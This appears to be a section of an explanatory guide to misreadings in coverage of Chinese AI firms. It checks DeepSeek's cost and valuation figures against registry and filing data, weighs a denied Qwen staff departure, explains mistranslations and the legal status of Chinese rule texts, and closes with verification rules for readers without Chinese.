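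Later writers have made mistakes in both directions. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments, lists $5.576 million in a column headed "Cost (USD)", which could badly mislead a minister about what a national model requires. TweakTown's *DeepSeek misled the AI market* applied the figure to R1, a different model, and accused DeepSeek of deception for leaving out costs it had openly excluded. Deccan Herald gave SemiAnalysis's server estimate as $1.3 billion. SemiAnalysis's text now gives $1.6 billion, but SemiAnalysis may have revised it.

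Automated fact-checking doesn't reliably solve the problem. In an example from *DeepResearchEval* (2026), an AI checker correctly flagged "2,788M" GPU hours as a mistake for 2.788 million, but then wrongly labeled the $5.6 million training cost a community estimate that doesn't appear in DeepSeek's paper.

### The $7.4 billion valuation

In June 2026 a headline gave DeepSeek's valuation as $7.4 billion, which was the amount the company had raised. *Inside DeepSeek's US$7.4 billion funding raise* (Li, 2026) correctly put the valuation at more than $50 billion.

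A reader can catch this kind of error by dividing the amount invested by the claimed valuation and comparing the result with the stake sold. Outside investors paid about 31 billion yuan for 8.8 percent of DeepSeek. If the whole company had been worth $7.4 billion, or 50 billion yuan, they would have received 62 percent, and Liang Wenfeng would have lost his majority.

Even careful reports disagreed about DeepSeek's valuation. 虎嗅 noted in May that reported figures had risen from $10 billion to $45 billion and then to $51.5 billion within 23 days. The terms may have changed that quickly, so each figure could have been accurate when someone leaked it. In June, 投中网's *DeepSeek投后估值接近4000亿元* (2026) reported a valuation of nearly 400 billion yuan.

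Disclosures by two listed companies provided much better evidence of the valuation. Anhui Korrun, a luggage maker, disclosed on 16 July that a fund it had invested in paid 2.9 billion yuan for an indirect stake of 0.8265 percent, which implies a valuation of 350.88 billion yuan. Jiuan Medical disclosed that a subsidiary had invested 750 million yuan for about 0.21 percent, which implies roughly 357 billion yuan. Neither company said whether the shares were new or existing, so the official price of the round could differ slightly.

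AsiaOne's story about the luggage maker, *Chinese filing implies DeepSeek valuation of around $67b* (2026), is also easy to misread, because the Singaporean site gives amounts in Singapore dollars. The valuation was about US$52 billion.

### Checking the autumn round against the registry

DeepSeek hasn't confirmed how much it raised in the autumn, but outsiders can check the press figures against its registry entry, which shows that the new investors' partnership holds 17.265 percent of the company. At the reported valuation of 615.5 billion yuan, that stake is worth 106.3 billion, less than 1 percent above the 105.5 billion DeepSeek reportedly raised.

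This agreement is limited evidence for the two press figures, because the registry can be used to check only the ratio between them. If DeepSeek had raised half as much at half the valuation, the percentages would have been the same. According to 钛媒体, both figures came from one foreign report on 30 October that cited anonymous sources.

One investor's stake provides a more independent check. 杨 reports that a fund managed by Monolith invested 7.5 billion yuan, and the fund is registered as holding 7.174 percent of the partnership, which implies 104.5 billion yuan for the whole partnership. DeepSeek also issued a small number of shares outside the partnership, worth about 1 billion yuan, bringing the total to 105.5 billion. Thirteen listed companies have money in the Monolith fund, and their disclosures make its size easier to verify than an anonymous tip.

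The published valuation of 615.5 billion yuan is harder to reconcile with the share figures. The new shares make up 17.43 percent of DeepSeek, so the 105.5 billion yuan raised implies a company worth about 605 billion, or 500 billion before the investment. Reuters had reported in July that DeepSeek wanted a valuation of about 500 billion. The published figure may therefore contain a wrong digit, or it may include shares promised to staff that aren't in the registry. 信報's *AI丨DeepSeek最新估值或達6078億元人民幣* (2026) gives 607.8 billion, so the evidence supports nothing more precise than "just over 600 billion."

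Registry records can also mislead readers who take them literally. The partnership's registered contributions total 3.44 billion yuan, a thirtieth of what it reportedly raised. The registered total is almost exactly 1,000 times the nominal value of the partnership's DeepSeek shares, so it looks like a bookkeeping convention rather than the amount investors paid.

In its Chinese report, Yicai attributed the valuation to earlier media reports. Yicai Global's English version left out that attribution and gave the valuation straight after the registry figures, so a reader could easily think the registry had confirmed it.

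### The disputed departure at Qwen

On 27 November 2026 a social media account called Top华人科创社 reported that the head of post-training at Alibaba's Qwen had left. Post-training teaches a finished base model to follow instructions and reason. Qwen denied the story the same day and said it would sue, according to TechNode's *Alibaba denies Qwen post-training chief's departure, plans lawsuit over rumor* (2026).

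Qwen pointed out that the account had even got the manager's name wrong, writing 周浩 instead of 周昊 (东方财富网, *阿里千问辟谣Qwen后训练负责人离职*, 2026). Both are "Zhou Hao" in English, so a foreign reader couldn't have noticed the mistake.

The report is probably false. Qwen named the man and denied the claim outright, and a false denial would be easy to expose if he soon joined a competitor. But Qwen has an interest in denying it, and the wrong character is weak evidence because Chinese typing software offers several characters for the same sound. Rumours about Qwen's staff aren't implausible either. Its former technical leader, Lin Junyang, left in 2026, though Alibaba denied other personnel rumours in June and September, according to headlines in 每日经济新闻. A planned lawsuit shows that Alibaba is angry, but only evidence presented in court would help settle the facts.

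### Mistranslations and laws that don't exist

A Chinese summary of The Information's June report shows how translation can reverse a fact about control. The state fund was the only outside investor that stayed out of Liang's partnership, as 郑 explains. But 三言财经's *DeepSeek完成超74亿美元融资，估值超500亿美元* (2026) said that Liang would keep control through a partnership linked to the national AI fund. The translator probably misread a statement that the fund was an exception as saying it was linked to the partnership. Anyone who relied on the summary would conclude that the state was involved in the partnership Liang uses to control the other investors' votes.

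The same summary gave CATL's investment as 10 billion yuan, twice the actual amount, and got the last character of Liang's name wrong. Most of its other details were right, which is another reason not to dismiss the Qwen story over a single wrong character.

Legal texts cause a different kind of error. In March 2024 a group of Chinese academics published a proposed AI law, and some foreign readers took it for a government bill. China still had no general AI law in July 2026. The words in a Chinese title usually prevent this mistake:

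| Chinese | Meaning | Binding? |
|---|---|---|
| 学者建议稿 | Scholars' proposal | No |
| 征求意见稿 | Draft for public comment | No |
| 暂行办法 | Interim measures | Yes, once in force |
| GB/T | Recommended national standard | Not by itself |

"Interim" often misleads English readers because it sounds tentative, but companies must obey the 2023 interim measures on chatbots like any other rules. One announcement can also contain both draft and binding rules. The October 2026 export controls included a draft list and a registration duty that took effect immediately, so it would have been wrong to call the whole package "a new law" or to dismiss it as a draft.

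### Two biases and their failed forecasts

Some observers exaggerate Chinese progress, either from enthusiasm or to warn of a threat. In January 2025 many investors concluded that DeepSeek had made large amounts of computing unnecessary. On 31 January, Patel and colleagues disputed the claims that AI needed no more computing and that the industry now had massive overcapacity. They turned out to be right. DeepSeek itself later raised 156 billion yuan, partly to buy computing.

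The investors had mistaken a normal trend for a break in it. Patel and colleagues cite estimates that the computing needed for a given ability falls by three-quarters every year. V3 roughly matched OpenAI's GPT-4o and came out seven months later, so on that trend alone it should have needed less than half as much computing.

Other observers underestimate Chinese developers, dismissing their models as copies that will always arrive years late. In May 2024 Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, said the United States was probably two or three years ahead of China in AI. OpenAI released GPT-4o that month, and DeepSeek's V3 matched it by December. Schmidt had already said in November that China's progress had shocked him.

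Copying explains some of Chinese developers' progress, since American developers have gathered evidence of distillation. But it can't explain original methods such as DeepSeek's compressed attention, which Patel and colleagues said had drawn interest from leading American labs. They expected Western developers to copy any improvement almost immediately after DeepSeek published it.

Patel and colleagues also expected Chinese models to take longer to match American ones, a forecast that is harder to score. R1 had matched OpenAI's o1 about four months after o1 was announced. The delay then grew to about eight months for DeepSeek V4 Pro, by the US government's estimate, but it stayed within the range of previous years and has recently shrunk in hacking. Whether the forecast was right depends on the starting point, which a useful forecast should specify.

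### Rules for readers without Chinese

- **Ask what the number measures.** Money raised, valuation, registered capital and annualised revenue can differ by a factor of ten or more. Divide one by another and see whether the result makes sense.
- **Check the units.** Chinese counts in 万 (10,000) and 亿 (100 million), so 1055亿 is 105.5 billion. Careless conversion often produces errors of a factor of ten. A dollar sign may also mean Singapore or Hong Kong dollars.
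- **Count original sources.** Ten articles that cite the same Reuters story are one source. Follow the links back until someone cites a document or a person.
- **Look for an English original.** Chinese developers usually publish their technical reports in English, and companies listed in Hong Kong file in both languages. The sentence that limits a claim is often right beside the famous number.
- **Search for names in Chinese characters.** Copy them from a Chinese article or a company's own page. An English spelling can match several people.
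- **Translate important sentences twice, with different tools.** Pay special attention to "not", "except" and "planned", because losing one of these words can reverse the meaning.
- **Find the date a rule takes effect.** If there isn't one, it may be a draft or a proposal.
- **Wait before believing news about staff.** A departure usually becomes clear within weeks, when the person announces a new job or appears at work.
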